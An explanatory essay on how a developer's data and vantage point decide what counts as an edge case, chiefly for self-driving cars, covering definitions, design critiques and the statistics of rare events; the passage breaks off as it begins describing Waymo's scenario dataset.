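# How a developer's vantage point decides what counts as an edge case

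## What is an edge case, and rare compared with what?

An edge case is a situation that the people who build a system treat as unusual. The term is used in software engineering, product design and especially the development of self-driving cars, where much of the argument about safety concerns situations that a car seldom meets. Whether a situation is unusual depends on what it is compared with. A tram crossing a junction is daily traffic in a city with a tramway. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026), a proposal for designing urban driving datasets, singles out crossings as important places to record, because tram accidents often happen there and because other road users have to notice a tram approaching a crossing without signals. But if a developer has gathered all its footage in a city without trams, its records contain none, and the first tram its cars meet will look like an extremely rare event.

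When someone calls a case rare or common, they are comparing it with a reference distribution, meaning a set of situations and how often each one occurs. In theory, that set could be all the driving in the world. Nobody has collected that, so in practice it is usually whatever data the developer has.

### Three meanings of one phrase

Classically, an edge case is an extreme input value. A loudspeaker that distorts only at full volume has an edge case at full volume. If it distorts only when the volume is at full, the bass is turned up and the room is humid, engineers call this a corner case, where several conditions meet. BSI's *Connected and automated mobility* (2023), the British standards body's vocabulary for self-driving vehicles, keeps this distinction but adds that the value or combination must be "rare". This addition matters because rarity depends on the surroundings, whereas a loudspeaker's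 maximum volume setting is the same in every country.

In the second meaning, an edge case is a rare event. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, define an edge case as a rare situation that still needs specific design attention, and they say that "rare" is relative. They mean situations that will happen often enough across a full fleet to cause trouble, but that the designers have not yet accounted for. An icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway together make a corner case, because each is ordinary and only the combination may be rare. The combination becomes an edge case only if it makes the system fail in some new way. They add that a change of city or season can leave a different set of edge cases unresolved.

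In machine learning the phrase has come to mean a situation missing from the training data. The technical term is out-of-distribution: unlike the data from which the system learned. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, turn this into a formal definition (they say "corner case", but the idea is the same). Let D be the set of labelled observations that the developer has collected, and P the distribution of observations within D. A new observation x with label y is a corner case if and only if

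P(x, y) ≈ 0.

Whether something is a corner case depends only on what D contains. Cityscapes, a well-known collection of street images, contains no bad weather and no aeroplanes, so for a system trained on it, rain is a corner case, as is an aeroplane on the road. If rainy images were added to D, rain would no longer be a corner case. Taken literally, the formula would make every new camera frame a corner case, because no two frames are identical. Schmidt and colleagues therefore estimate how close a new image is to the training images.

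The three meanings often coincide, which is probably why people confuse them, but a situation can fit one without fitting the others. A light haze is neither extreme nor rare, yet Koopman, Kane and Black give it as an example of something that can make a car's perception fail because of a gap in the training data. Schmidt and colleagues found that an earlier catalogue of driving situations lists the traffic jam as an anomaly, although the cars from BMW and Daimler that can drive themselves under limited conditions do so only in traffic jams.

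The long tail is the set of situations that are each rare but together too common to ignore. *Dash2Sim* (2026), a method for turning dashcam videos of roadworks into simulations, places the long tail inside a fixed operational design domain, meaning the places, roads, weather and speeds in which the maker intends the vehicle to work. Within those limits, each extra hour of driving mostly repeats situations already recorded, so collecting rare events takes more and more driving. Roadworks are a good example because they have unusual objects (barrels, arrow boards), layouts that contradict the map, and people directing traffic by hand.

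Which driving conditions count as rare depends, again, on who recorded the data. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) presents a thousand unusual driving scenarios collected over two years. Its list of long-tail conditions includes accidents, road closures and night-time. Night is common, so it can count as rare only in comparison with a collection recorded mostly by day. The paper compares its scenarios with established datasets, which contain mostly ordinary driving. In nuScenes, for example, driving straight ahead and regular turns account for about 90% of manoeuvres.

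### Koopman's argument: in the eye of the beholder

Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about thirty years, uses the third meaning. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), he describes a familiar quarrel over videos of robotaxis doing something embarrassing. The company's supporters call the event a rare edge case and ask for patience, while other people reply that it can't be rare because it has happened to them. Koopman thinks both sides are arguing about the wrong quantity. The car may handle a situation badly if the training data under-represents it, regardless of whether people find the situation rare or even whether it is objectively common.

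In his working definition, edge cases are things that are under-represented in the training data or missing from it. They may be rare objects, events or combinations, but they may also be quite common things that happened to be absent where and when the developer collected its data. His examples are heavy parkas in summer, ice cream trucks in winter, and high-visibility vests for a car whose training avoided construction zones. His own team found something similar to the last example when an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. The system had apparently learned from neither building sites nor rainy days, when yellow raincoats are common.

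Combinations make the definition harder to apply. A pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign will each appear in any good dataset. If the pole stands in the ground and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross if they mean to, and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker flips the sign to "slow". Whether the data includes the second situation depends on how it is described, because every situation is missing if the description is detailed enough, and hardly any is if it is coarse enough. Calling a situation "under-represented" therefore always involves an unstated choice by someone at the developer about which differences count.

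Koopman also goes further than he needs to when he writes that, unless the equipment is defective, a vehicle that makes a mistake has by definition met an edge case. This stops developers from using "edge case" as an excuse, since every error then points back to the training. But it also means that no failure could count against the theory. His own essay contains an awkward example, citing press coverage from March 2026 of a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. If a developer adds the missing examples and the car still fails, the problem may lie in how the system learns, and calling the school bus "under-represented" doesn't explain the failure. The working definition is more useful for describing data than for diagnosing every mistake.

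His distinction between frequency and risk holds however we define an edge case. A rare event with severe consequences still needs handling, and a near miss is a safety problem even if nobody was hurt.

### What makes up a vantage point

If rarity depends on the reference distribution, someone has to choose that distribution. A similar choice arises with the related idea of an outlier. Workshop slides published by Connected Automated Driving (2021), a European information platform, quote a handbook of the US standards institute on outliers, which are observations abnormally far from the others. Under the handbook's definition, the analyst or a consensus process decides what counts as abnormal.

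A developer decides from where it stands. Its vantage point is what it can observe from its position, and this has several parts.

Logs have systematic gaps. Koopman, Kane and Black imagine an emergency braking system that works badly in tight curves. If human drivers habitually slow down there, the flaw won't appear in crash records and will emerge only when a computer takes the same curve faster.

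What counts as rare depends on the place, because climate and road layout vary, and so do the habits that residents consider normal. Koopman's examples of local habits include putting out chairs to hold a parking space, families walking to worship on Friday evenings, and the "Pittsburgh Left", in which a driver turns across the oncoming traffic just as the light goes green.

The right action in the same traffic scene depends on local law. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a test of driving knowledge across countries, is built on 13 kinds of traffic situation, with a separate entry for each country that records the scene, the governing rule and the action a driver should take. The list also reflects a vantage point, since it draws on crowdsourced traffic rules from Wikipedia and earlier studies of driving behaviour. *GeoDrive-Bench* describes the 13 kinds as covering the differences seen in six existing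 datasets, so a country absent from those datasets could easily have a kind of situation that the list omits.

A developer's customers and staff also affect which users it considers rare. The content strategist Sara Wachter-Boettcher, interviewed by McPheeters in *Design for Real Life*, says that companies have never trained their teams to imagine users as different from themselves. She points to Apple's Health app, which had no period tracker for a year after its launch. A low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text or labelled data, may have tens of millions of speakers, but they will seem rare to a developer whose staff cannot read it and whose logs barely contain it.

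### How tests inherit the vantage point

Developers commonly train on one part of the data they have collected and hold out another for testing. Since both parts come from the same source, whatever is missing from the first is generally missing from the second. If neither part contains trams, a high test score is little evidence of how well the system handles them.

A test suite is a set of cases that someone chose or wrote to test specific behaviour. For automated vehicles, it often draws on a scenario library, an organised collection of driving situations. A suite can include situations that are missing from the collected data, but only if its writers can think of them. Koopman, Kane and Black recall the "pesticide paradox", which the software tester Boris Beizer described in 1990. According to this paradox, once engineers have fixed a system until it passes every test, it is free only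 of the bugs those tests can detect.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers share to compare systems, so everyone who uses it adopts one team's choice of items. In red teaming, which is less structured, people try to make a system fail or cause harm to find its weaknesses. They often work through a harm taxonomy, a list of the categories of harm to look for.

### Stress cases, and who is still outside them

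Product designers have a different complaint about the phrase "edge case." In December 2014 Facebook promoted a feature called Year in Review, which filled an album with the posts that had drawn the most comments, shares and likes, and offered the caption "I had a great year." On Christmas Eve the web designer Eric Meyer opened the site and saw a picture of his daughter Rebecca, who had died of brain cancer that June on her sixth birthday, framed by dancing clip-art figures. Meyer and Wachter-Boettcher (2016), in *Challenge Your Vision*, the opening chapter of their book *Design for Real Life*, report that the feature showed other users their burning apartment or the urn with their father's ashes. Zeldman (2016), in *Identify “stress cases” and design with compassion*, supposes that nobody planning the feature had asked about a user whose year had been the worst of their life.

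Koopman's definition does not quite cover this case, because Facebook had the data. It had well over a billion users, including bereaved people, whose saddest posts rose to the top because friends had responded to them. The team had measured its feature against an imagined user, which shows that a reference distribution can be imagined rather than drawn from data.

Meyer and Wachter-Boettcher conclude that the label draws a moral boundary but presents it as a technical one. They write that edge cases mark the border between "the people you're willing to help and the ones you're comfortable marginalizing", a passage TC Camp quotes in a review of their book. They propose "stress case" instead. In a later chapter, *Incorporate Stress Cases*, they ask the reader to compare two descriptions of someone trying to close an account in a hurry. The problem can wait if it is called an edge case, but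 "stress case" suggests a person with an urgent reason.

The chapter includes no measurements of whether teams behave differently after the change of name, and a busy team can presumably postpone a stress case too. Its hospital exercise is more persuasive. It considers three kinds of visitor (a patient with a routine appointment, someone visiting a sick relative, and the parent of a child who has arrived by helicopter) at three times of day. Over the whole day, the parent is the exception. At midnight there are no appointments and visiting hours are over, so the parent is the only visitor left, in a lift that plays recordings of cheerful children. This happened to Meyer and his wife. A team can see the problem by counting the midnight visitors separately, without having to become more compassionate.

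Afsaneh Rigot, a researcher who documents how police and others use apps against queer people in the Middle East and North Africa, thinks the proposal doesn't go far enough. She objects in the Belfer Center's *Don't Call Us Edge Cases* (2022) that Meyer and Wachter-Boettcher are still concerned with the emotional circumstances of mainstream users, presumably white and American, whom companies already have a commercial reason to please. The people whose cases she documents face entrapment and arrest, and companies repeatedly told her that these cases were "edge".

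Rigot's alternative, set out in the Belfer Center's *Design From the Margins* (2022), is to begin with what she calls decentered cases, the people a technology harms most and society protects least. Designers would work from these people's needs from the start rather than adding protections after release. Her best evidence is the dating app Grindr, which let users disguise its icon as a calendar or a calculator so that it might go unnoticed in a first police search. Grindr at first made the feature fully available only in high-risk countries, but it proved so popular that the company extended it to everyone for free. Rigot infers that what works for decentered cases will "always" carry over to the wider public. One popular feature is too little evidence for "always", but it does show that a need can look marginal simply because nobody had offered to meet it.

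### Why someone still has to rank

Engineers have a good reply to this, which is that every case a team handles takes work and often inconveniences other users. Platt (2010), in *Don't Get Me Started*, a column for programmers, argues that a program that pleases 99 users out of 100 is doing well, especially if pleasing the last one would annoy the rest. His example is the question "Do you want to save your changes?", which interrupts everybody and lets a stray click destroy their work, all for the few occasions when someone wants to discard it. He would serve the main case and fix edge cases as they arise.

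Hillel Wayne's *Edge Case Poisoning* (Computer Things, 2020) describes how edge cases complicate a data model. He tries to store the recipes of a confectionery book as data. A list of ingredients with weights would fit about 90% of them, but one recipe counts lemon skins rather than weighing them, another needs foil cups that nobody eats, and the recipe for fondant lists fondant as an optional ingredient, which sends a naive program into an endless loop. By the end his model is several times as complicated, and everyone who uses it has to deal with the complications.

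Platt exempts life-critical systems such as air traffic control, and self-driving cars surely belong with them. Fixing cases as they arise is a poor plan for such systems because somebody may be hurt each time, and Koopman, Kane and Black doubt that it works when rare cases are practically endless. But developers of these systems still have to choose which cases to handle. Koopman says that nobody can catch every edge case, and that the question is whether developers can catch enough of them for people to accept the remaining risk.

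A team has to prioritize some cases over others, and if it ranks them by frequency, it needs a count. Platt's 99 happy users are an illustration, and he doesn't say which hundred people he means. Wayne's 90% comes from one book about confectionery, and he wonders what would happen to the model if he added cheesemaking.

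## What can a developer's data say about situations it does not contain?

How often something happens depends on where it is counted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tram crosses in front of a car once per 200,000 miles in city A, which has a single tourist line, and once per 20 miles in city B, which has a large network. A car that drives 100 miles a day would meet a tram about once every five and a half years in A and five times a day in B.

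Now suppose a developer runs a fleet in both cities but does 95% of its miles in A. The rate for the whole fleet is the average of the two cities' rates, weighted by miles:

0.95 × 1/200,000 + 0.05 × 1/20 ≈ 1/400.

The fleet meets one tram per 400 miles, but that rate is five hundred times too high for A and twenty times too low for B. It depends mainly on how much the fleet drives in B, where 99.8% of the encounters happen. If the fleet drove only 0.1% of its miles in B, it would meet about one tram per 18,000 miles. If it never drove there, it would meet one per 200,000 miles, and the developer could honestly call trams an edge case.

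Real road statistics vary in the same way, though less. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, give about one death per 74 million miles driven in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the Turnpike, the safest. A company that tested on the Turnpike and compared itself with the state average would have an advantage unrelated to its software.

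### What a clean record proves

A developer that has never recorded some event can still put an upper limit on how common it is. Suppose the event has probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely, so the largest p still in play satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This result is called the rule of three. If an event does not occur in n trials, its probability is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

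Doctors have used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded fellow surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when many were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 such operations without cutting a bile duct can rule out a risk above 3%, but the risk could still be high enough to worry a patient.

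*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists also apply the rule to subgroups such as age bands. A record with no cases is often weaker evidence about a subgroup than it seems. If a trial has 3,000 patients, 60 of them over eighty, and no cases of liver failure, the upper limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, for the patients as a whole, but 3/60, or 5%, for those over eighty. Anyone who quotes the 0.1% to an eighty-five-year-old is assuming that old people react to the drug as younger ones do. If the trial had included nobody over eighty, n would be zero for that group and the data would set no limit.

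*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models. If a model responds harmfully to 1% of prompts, a test with 299 prompts has less than a 5% chance of missing the problem. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to meet that standard but far too small for rarer harms. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.05%. After 520 prompts without a harmful answer, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 44%. If the two candidate rates were 1% and 0.5%, the same result would lower it to about 7%.

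For cars the numbers are much larger. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle kills people no more often than American drivers do, a developer would need about 222 million miles without a death, three times the 74 million miles Americans drive per death. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) suggests testing for three to ten times the expected distance between mishaps. If the target is one critical mishap per 100 million miles, the upper end is a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world. Kalra and Paddock estimated in the RAND study *Driving to Safety* that demonstrating reliability by driving alone could take hundreds of billions of miles for some measures.

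All of this assumes that the trials are independent and come from the conditions in which the system will be used. Cars in a fleet share the same software, and unusual events often affect many of them at once. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) lists Halloween costumes, blizzards and the change to summer time. A million miles driven in one July would test the cars in heat but not in snow. Kaur separately requires that test prompts resemble what users will send. Adding more prompts from the same source does not help to meet that requirement.

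### Estimating how much is missing

The rule of three is about an event that the developer already has in mind. To estimate how much it has missed altogether, a developer can use a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out while breaking German ciphers. The Good–Turing estimate says that the chance of the next case being of a new type is about

(number of types seen exactly once) / n,

where n is the number of cases so far. If a log contains 10,000 prompts, and 120 types of prompt appear in it exactly once, about 1.2% of future prompts will be of types that the log lacks. (These numbers, too, are invented.)

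A developer can use a log to estimate how often prompts of a type missing from it will arrive. If we remove one prompt at random and treat it as the next to arrive, it will be new to the remaining log only if it was the sole example of its type. The chance of picking such a prompt is 120 in 10,000. The next real prompt should have about the same chance of being a new type, provided that it comes from the same source.

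*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee of this estimate's accuracy. With 10,000 independent prompts, the true share is within about five percentage points of the estimate at 95% confidence, so the 1.2% could in principle be as high as 6.3%. With a million prompts, the margin shrinks to about half a point. The estimate is usually closer than this, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution.

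A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as a type. The estimate will be close to 100% if every differently worded prompt is its own type, since nearly all 10,000 will be unique, and zero if the only types are "question" and "instruction". Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) had this problem in *Blind-Spot Mass*, which measures the share of use that falls in "states" with fewer than some minimum number of examples. Their data came from motion sensors worn by two people. Sorting the recordings by activity alone (walking, climbing stairs and so on) gave 14 states. Sorting them by sensor tilt and movement intensity as well gave 78, and the poorly covered share went up although the recordings were the same.

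Pal and colleagues divided a second set of recordings still more finely and found that about 95% of the data lay in states with fewer than five examples. Diagnosis codes from 275 hospital admissions gave the same figure, and they conclude that such gaps are a general property of machine learning in use. The match is weak support for that conclusion, because they chose how finely to divide the sensor data, and 275 admissions spread over many diagnoses are bound to leave most codes with few examples. They also took each state's probability to be its share of the data, which gives any state that never occurred a probability of zero. The 95% therefore measures only how thin the coverage is among states that did occur.

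Even a perfect estimate applies only to the population that was sampled. If all 10,000 prompts came from users in one country, 1.2% is the unseen share for those users. If the developer then launches in a second country where half the prompts are of new types, the calculation on the old log will still give 1.2%.

### Why reweighting cannot fill a gap

Importance weighting is a standard way to correct a sample with the wrong proportions. Each case gets a weight equal to its probability in the target population divided by its probability in the sample. Suppose the developer of the fleet with 95% of its miles in city A wants to estimate how the fleet would perform in a service split evenly between A and B. The developer would multiply the results from A by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and the results from B by 0.5/0.05, or 10.

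This works as long as the sample includes every kind of situation. When B's share of the log is tiny, each mile in B gets a large weight, so one unusual afternoon can change the result substantially. When B's share is zero, the weight is undefined, because it would be 0.5 divided by zero. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that the weighted error equals the true error if the sample covers the target population. If it doesn't, the weighted error is lower than the true error for any model, because the weighted sum leaves out the errors made in the missing situations.

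Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the car mishandles 2% of junctions in A and 20% in B. In a service split evenly between them, the true error rate is 11%. The weighted calculation on a log from A alone gives half of 2%, which is 1%. Omitting B's errors can only lower the estimate, so the mistake always favours the developer.

Fang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy task in which a model learns to separate red points from blue ones in a grid of four squares. The training data covers only the two squares on the left. In one arrangement of the colours, reweighting still does well because the boundary learned on the left happens to continue correctly to the right. In another, it fails completely. Their own method works in both arrangements, but it is given only one labelled point from each of the four squares, and it adds the two from the right-hand squares to the training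 data.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) states that without enough overlap between the developer's data and the target population, nobody can reliably estimate the error in that population "without further assumptions". Developers do make such assumptions, for instance that a car that copes with buses will also cope with trams. That may well be true, but a log without trams can't provide the evidence for it.

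### Koopman's heavy tail

City B is missing from the log because the developer didn't drive there. Even a log that samples the right places in the right proportions can miss rare situations, because there are so many of them. Koopman, whose working definition of an edge case is something the training data under-represents, has compared this to studying a lottery by recording a million tickets. The record would probably include one $50,000 prize and no jackpot.

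In the NASA slides, he asks where a developer will be after a billion miles of testing. He imagines a car that meets an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles and considers two ways the surprises might be distributed.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| How often the car meets any one kind | once per 100 million miles | once per 100 billion miles |
| Surprises of all kinds, before any fixes | one per million miles | one per million miles |
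| Kinds seen in a billion test miles | practically all, about 10 times each | about 1% |
| Surprises after fixing every kind seen | none, with luck | one per 1.01 million miles |

Both cars are equally dangerous at the start, and both produce about a thousand surprises during the test. If a car has only 100 kinds of surprise, the engineers see the same problems repeatedly and can fix them all. Nearly every surprise is new in the car with 100,000 kinds, so after a thousand repairs, 99,000 kinds remain and surprises are only 1% less frequent. To double the distance between surprises, the engineers would have to see and fix half of the kinds, which would take about 69 billion miles of driving.

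Koopman calls this a testing ceiling. His post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, finding failures and fixing them. The arithmetic also favors the developer. Koopman, Kane and Black point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, so strictly speaking the developer should restart its count of test miles after each repair.

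The Good–Turing estimate can help a developer find out whether its car faces many kinds of surprise or few. If there are 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the thousand surprises in a billion miles will be the only one of their kind, so the developer can estimate that about 99% of future surprises will be of new kinds. If there are 100 kinds, hardly any will be unique. But after only ten million miles, both cars will have had about ten surprises, most of them different from each other, and the engineers will have no way to tell the two cases apart.

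Koopman invented these numbers to make a point, and on his slide about the real world he puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The argument also assumes that each repair removes only one kind of surprise. Learning to avoid a stray cow might also teach the car to avoid horses and deer. If each repair dealt with fifty related kinds, a thousand repairs would remove half of the 100,000 and double the distance between surprises. The benefit of repairs therefore depends a lot on how well the system generalises, which the mileage doesn't show. Koopman accepts in his post that inferring whole classes of unusual situations from road data will help, but adds that cars must also be able to detect when they are facing a surprise.

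The long tail of language is easier to measure. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, cites an analysis of 4.2 billion words of Reddit posts. The 1,000 most common words made up nearly three quarters of the text, the top 10,000 nearly 93% and the top 100,000 nearly 99%. Each tenfold increase in vocabulary added less coverage than the one before, and well over three million distinct words made up the last 1%. Talwar takes this as good news because it suggests that a moderate number of words is enough to evaluate a program that reads English aloud. That is surely right for the typical sentence.

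### What an average rewards

Developers usually sum up their tests in an average, and an average has its own effect on what they repair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group of users accounts for 98% of a product's use and another for 2%. The product fails the majority 1% of the time and the minority 30% of the time. Overall it fails

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 30% = 1.58%

of the time. If the engineers halve the majority's failures, the average improves by 0.49 percentage points. If they halve the minority's, it improves by 0.30. A team with time for one project, judged by the average, will therefore choose the majority, although a minority user is thirty times as likely to meet a failure.

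Once the minority's share of use passes about 3.2%, halving the minority's failures becomes the better way to lower the average failure rate. But the developer gets that share from the log, and people tend to stop using a product that fails them nearly one time in three. If half of the minority users gave up, the average would fall from 1.58% to 1.29% without the developer doing anything, almost exactly as far as if it had halved their failures.

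In *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) argue that ordinary test scores have this bias built in. Each test item counts equally, so failures on common cases affect the score most and failures on rare ones least. In their example, an image system is tested on a collection with few people in it, so its mistakes about people barely affect the score. The score also ignores context, so a missed stop sign counts the same whether or not a cyclist is crossing.

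The mix of items can even change which product looks better. Suppose two models both answer 95% of easy questions correctly, but one answers 60% of hard questions correctly and the other 40%. On a benchmark with 90% easy questions, they score 91.5% and 89.5%, which is nearly a tie. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, they score 77.5% and 67.5%. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes this mismatch between the questions in a benchmark and those the evaluator cares about.

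A benchmark can also give rare cases too much weight. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) observes that BIG-bench's 204 tasks include many unusual ones by design, so its average doesn't describe typical use. It recommends publishing the average, a measure of how much results vary between tasks, a score weighted by actual use where possible, and a separate test of the most harmful failures. A reader could then see the 30% as well as the 1.58%.

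### Rare per mile, daily for one person

Rates per mile or per prompt also don't show how failures are distributed among individuals. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a day in a district where a woman pushes a handcart across the same road every morning. One car meets her each day, which is one encounter per million miles. If the cars fail to recognise her one time in ten, the developer will record one such failure per ten million miles, but she will have a narrow escape about every ten days.

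When failures affect people at random, a fleet's average gives each person a rough idea of their own risk, but not when the failures depend on something lasting about the person, such as how they move or what they wear. The same is true of Talwar's rare words. A program that mispronounces one surname makes a negligible number of errors across all English text, but the person with that name hears one in every letter it reads to them. The disputes Koopman describes over whether a robotaxi's mistake was rare are perhaps so seldom resolved because the company is counting miles, while the person who says "it happened to me" may be counting crossings.

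### When frequency is the right weight

It can still be right to weight cases by frequency. Talwar imagines a transit agency with a chatbot in its app. Passengers will constantly ask how much a monthly pass costs, and an evaluation that left out this question would be bad, even if the answer appears many times in the training data. If every failure does the same harm and the aim is to minimise total harm, frequency is the right weight. In the example with two groups of users, halving the majority's failures prevents 49 failures per 10,000 uses, while halving the minority's prevents 30. A developer that chose to help the minority for fairness would allow 19 more failures per 10,000 uses.

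That defence holds only if the frequencies describe everyone who could be harmed, and those in a developer's log often don't. Failures also differ in how much harm they do. Pal and colleagues offer a version of their measure that multiplies each state's probability by a weight for risk. In their example, walking downstairs makes up 8.6% of the recordings and falling forwards 7.3%, but weights of 0.6 and 1.0 make falling forwards the bigger concern. They call these weights illustrative. Somebody has to choose the weights, because sensor data can't determine how much worse a fall is than a stumble on the stairs.

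People may also care about who is harmed, not only how many. Koopman and Widen imagine automated vehicles that halve road deaths, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who says that a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians may not be acceptable, even though it saves 900 lives overall. Koopman and Widen are mostly predicting what the public will accept. A committed utilitarian could reply that the public would be wrong to reject such a vehicle, because what matters is the total number of lives saved.

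That disagreement is about values, and it affects which failure rate an engineer's dashboard should show. The product in the example fails 1.58% of the time if each use counts equally, and 15.5% if each group does. When groups count equally, halving the minority's failures improves the score thirty times as much as halving the majority's. A developer that judges itself by its worst-served group would report 30%. All three figures come from the same log, and the developer has to decide on other grounds which one its engineers should try to reduce.

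## How do self-driving car developers build libraries of rare scenarios?

Rare situations take a long time to encounter on the road, so developers of self-driving cars also collect them deliberately in scenario libraries. Engineers pick situations from these libraries to stage in a simulator or on a test track. According to *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2024), a position paper from the Dutch research institute TNO, industry and regulators agree that mileage matters less than how well a car handles the scenarios it can meet in its operational design domain.

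Developers fill these libraries in two ways, which *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) calls knowledge-driven and data-driven. Either experts write down situations they expect to be difficult, or engineers search records of real driving. Each method can find situations that the other misses. *A Needle in a Haystack* (2021), a paper on urban testing, suggests that recordings of ordinary driving may cover more kinds of situation, while crash records may be better for finding those that make a system fail. It describes combining all these sources into one accepted library as an unsolved problem.

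### Categories written by experts

*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) sorts the corner cases a car's cameras might capture into five levels, ordered by how hard they should be to detect.

| Level | What is unusual | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Part or all of the image is spoiled | Glare at the end of a tunnel; a leaf on the windscreen |
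| Domain | The whole setting has changed | Piles of snow in February; driving on the left in Britain |
| Object | Something unfamiliar appears | A bear in a residential street; a person with a wheeled walking frame and another on crutches |
| Scene | Familiar things appear in an odd place or number | A fallen tree; a demonstration; a rush-hour traffic jam |
| Scenario | Events unfold in a risky or unfamiliar way | A person stepping out from behind a parked trailer; joining a motorway |

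Three of the four authors work at the Technical University of Braunschweig and one at Volkswagen. They measure corner cases against "what is generally considered normal traffic behavior", and their examples show that they mean normal in continental Europe. Each is a short story told by a "we" who lives in a city there and goes on holiday through the Channel Tunnel to Britain, where traffic drives on the left. A British developer would presumably have listed driving in France instead.

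Breitenstein and colleagues' catalogue of corner cases puts people with walking aids in the same category as a bear. The training data could easily contain few of either, so the category may fit the data, but people with walking aids are common on the street outside a hospital. For joining a motorway, Breitenstein and colleagues do give a reason based on data, which is that the system has seen lane changes and turns but not this manoeuvre. Their catalogue therefore uses two reference distributions, a general idea of normal traffic and a particular training set, and they don't always say which one makes an example unusual. The choice matters because they intend the examples almost as instructions for teams going out to record corner cases.

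*Space, Time, and Interaction* (Rösch, Heidecker and colleagues, 2022) classifies the paths that road users take rather than what a camera sees. Its 31 categories come from a grid. The rows give the origin of the problem, such as perception, decision making, risk tolerance, or mechanical failure, and the columns give the information needed to notice it. For example, a car's own path shows that it took a sharp bend too fast, but detecting that it ran a red light also requires information about the light.

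Under one definition, a corner case is a highly relevant path that is usually also very rare and anomalous. In this account, how unexpected a path is depends on prior knowledge and the dataset, while its relevance depends mostly on the task. For example, a pedestrian might kneel in the middle of the road to tie a shoelace while the nearest car is far away. This is a corner case for a team trying to predict how pedestrians move, but a team that only wants its car to drive safely can ignore it until the car gets close.

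Fourteen cameras recorded 13 hours of traffic at a research junction in Braunschweig, where drivers keep making U-turns despite a sign forbidding them. These U-turns are Rösch and colleagues' main example of a corner case from real traffic, though they are not obviously rare. Rösch and colleagues count such a U-turn as a corner case because it breaks a rule, and they attribute it to the driver's knowledge. But the drivers may know about the sign and not care, and Rösch and colleagues themselves warn that it is often impossible to tell from a recorded path whether missing knowledge caused an error.

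Relevance can also go into a formula, as a weight on a model's mistakes. In this version an observation x is a corner case if

E[w(x, y, c) · l(ŷ, y)] > τ.

Here y is the correct answer, ŷ is the best model's answer, and l is the loss, which measures how bad the mistake is. The weight w measures how much the case matters for the task c, E is the average over the answers that could be correct, and τ is a threshold. The definition no longer includes rarity, so a common situation counts if the model handles it badly and it matters enough.

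Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mistake has a loss of 1 and the threshold τ is 0.4. A model misses pedestrians just ahead of the car 5% of the time, and the team gives them a weight w of 10, so they score 0.5 and count as a corner case. The model misses distant cyclists 30% of the time, but with a weight of 1 they score only 0.3. If the team raises that weight to 2, they score 0.6 and become a corner case too, although neither the model nor the traffic has changed. The formula is useful because it makes the decision visible, but someone at the developer still chooses w and τ.

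The error rate is also hard to know for unfamiliar cases. A developer with no correct answers to check the model against has to estimate the loss from the model's confidence. If the model is confidently wrong about a person unlike anyone in its training data, the estimate will be low and the formula will miss that person.

When the French transport directorate DGITM (2025) drew up a list of scenarios, it asked experts from public administrations and technical organisations to imagine some, and they suggested scenarios that existing lists lacked. That is a good reason to ask more people, although the new list will still reflect who was invited.

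### Waymo's search through its own logs

A company with a large fleet can search its driving recordings instead. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, did this to build a public dataset of difficult driving. The dataset is for researchers who train a single model to plan a driving path from camera images.

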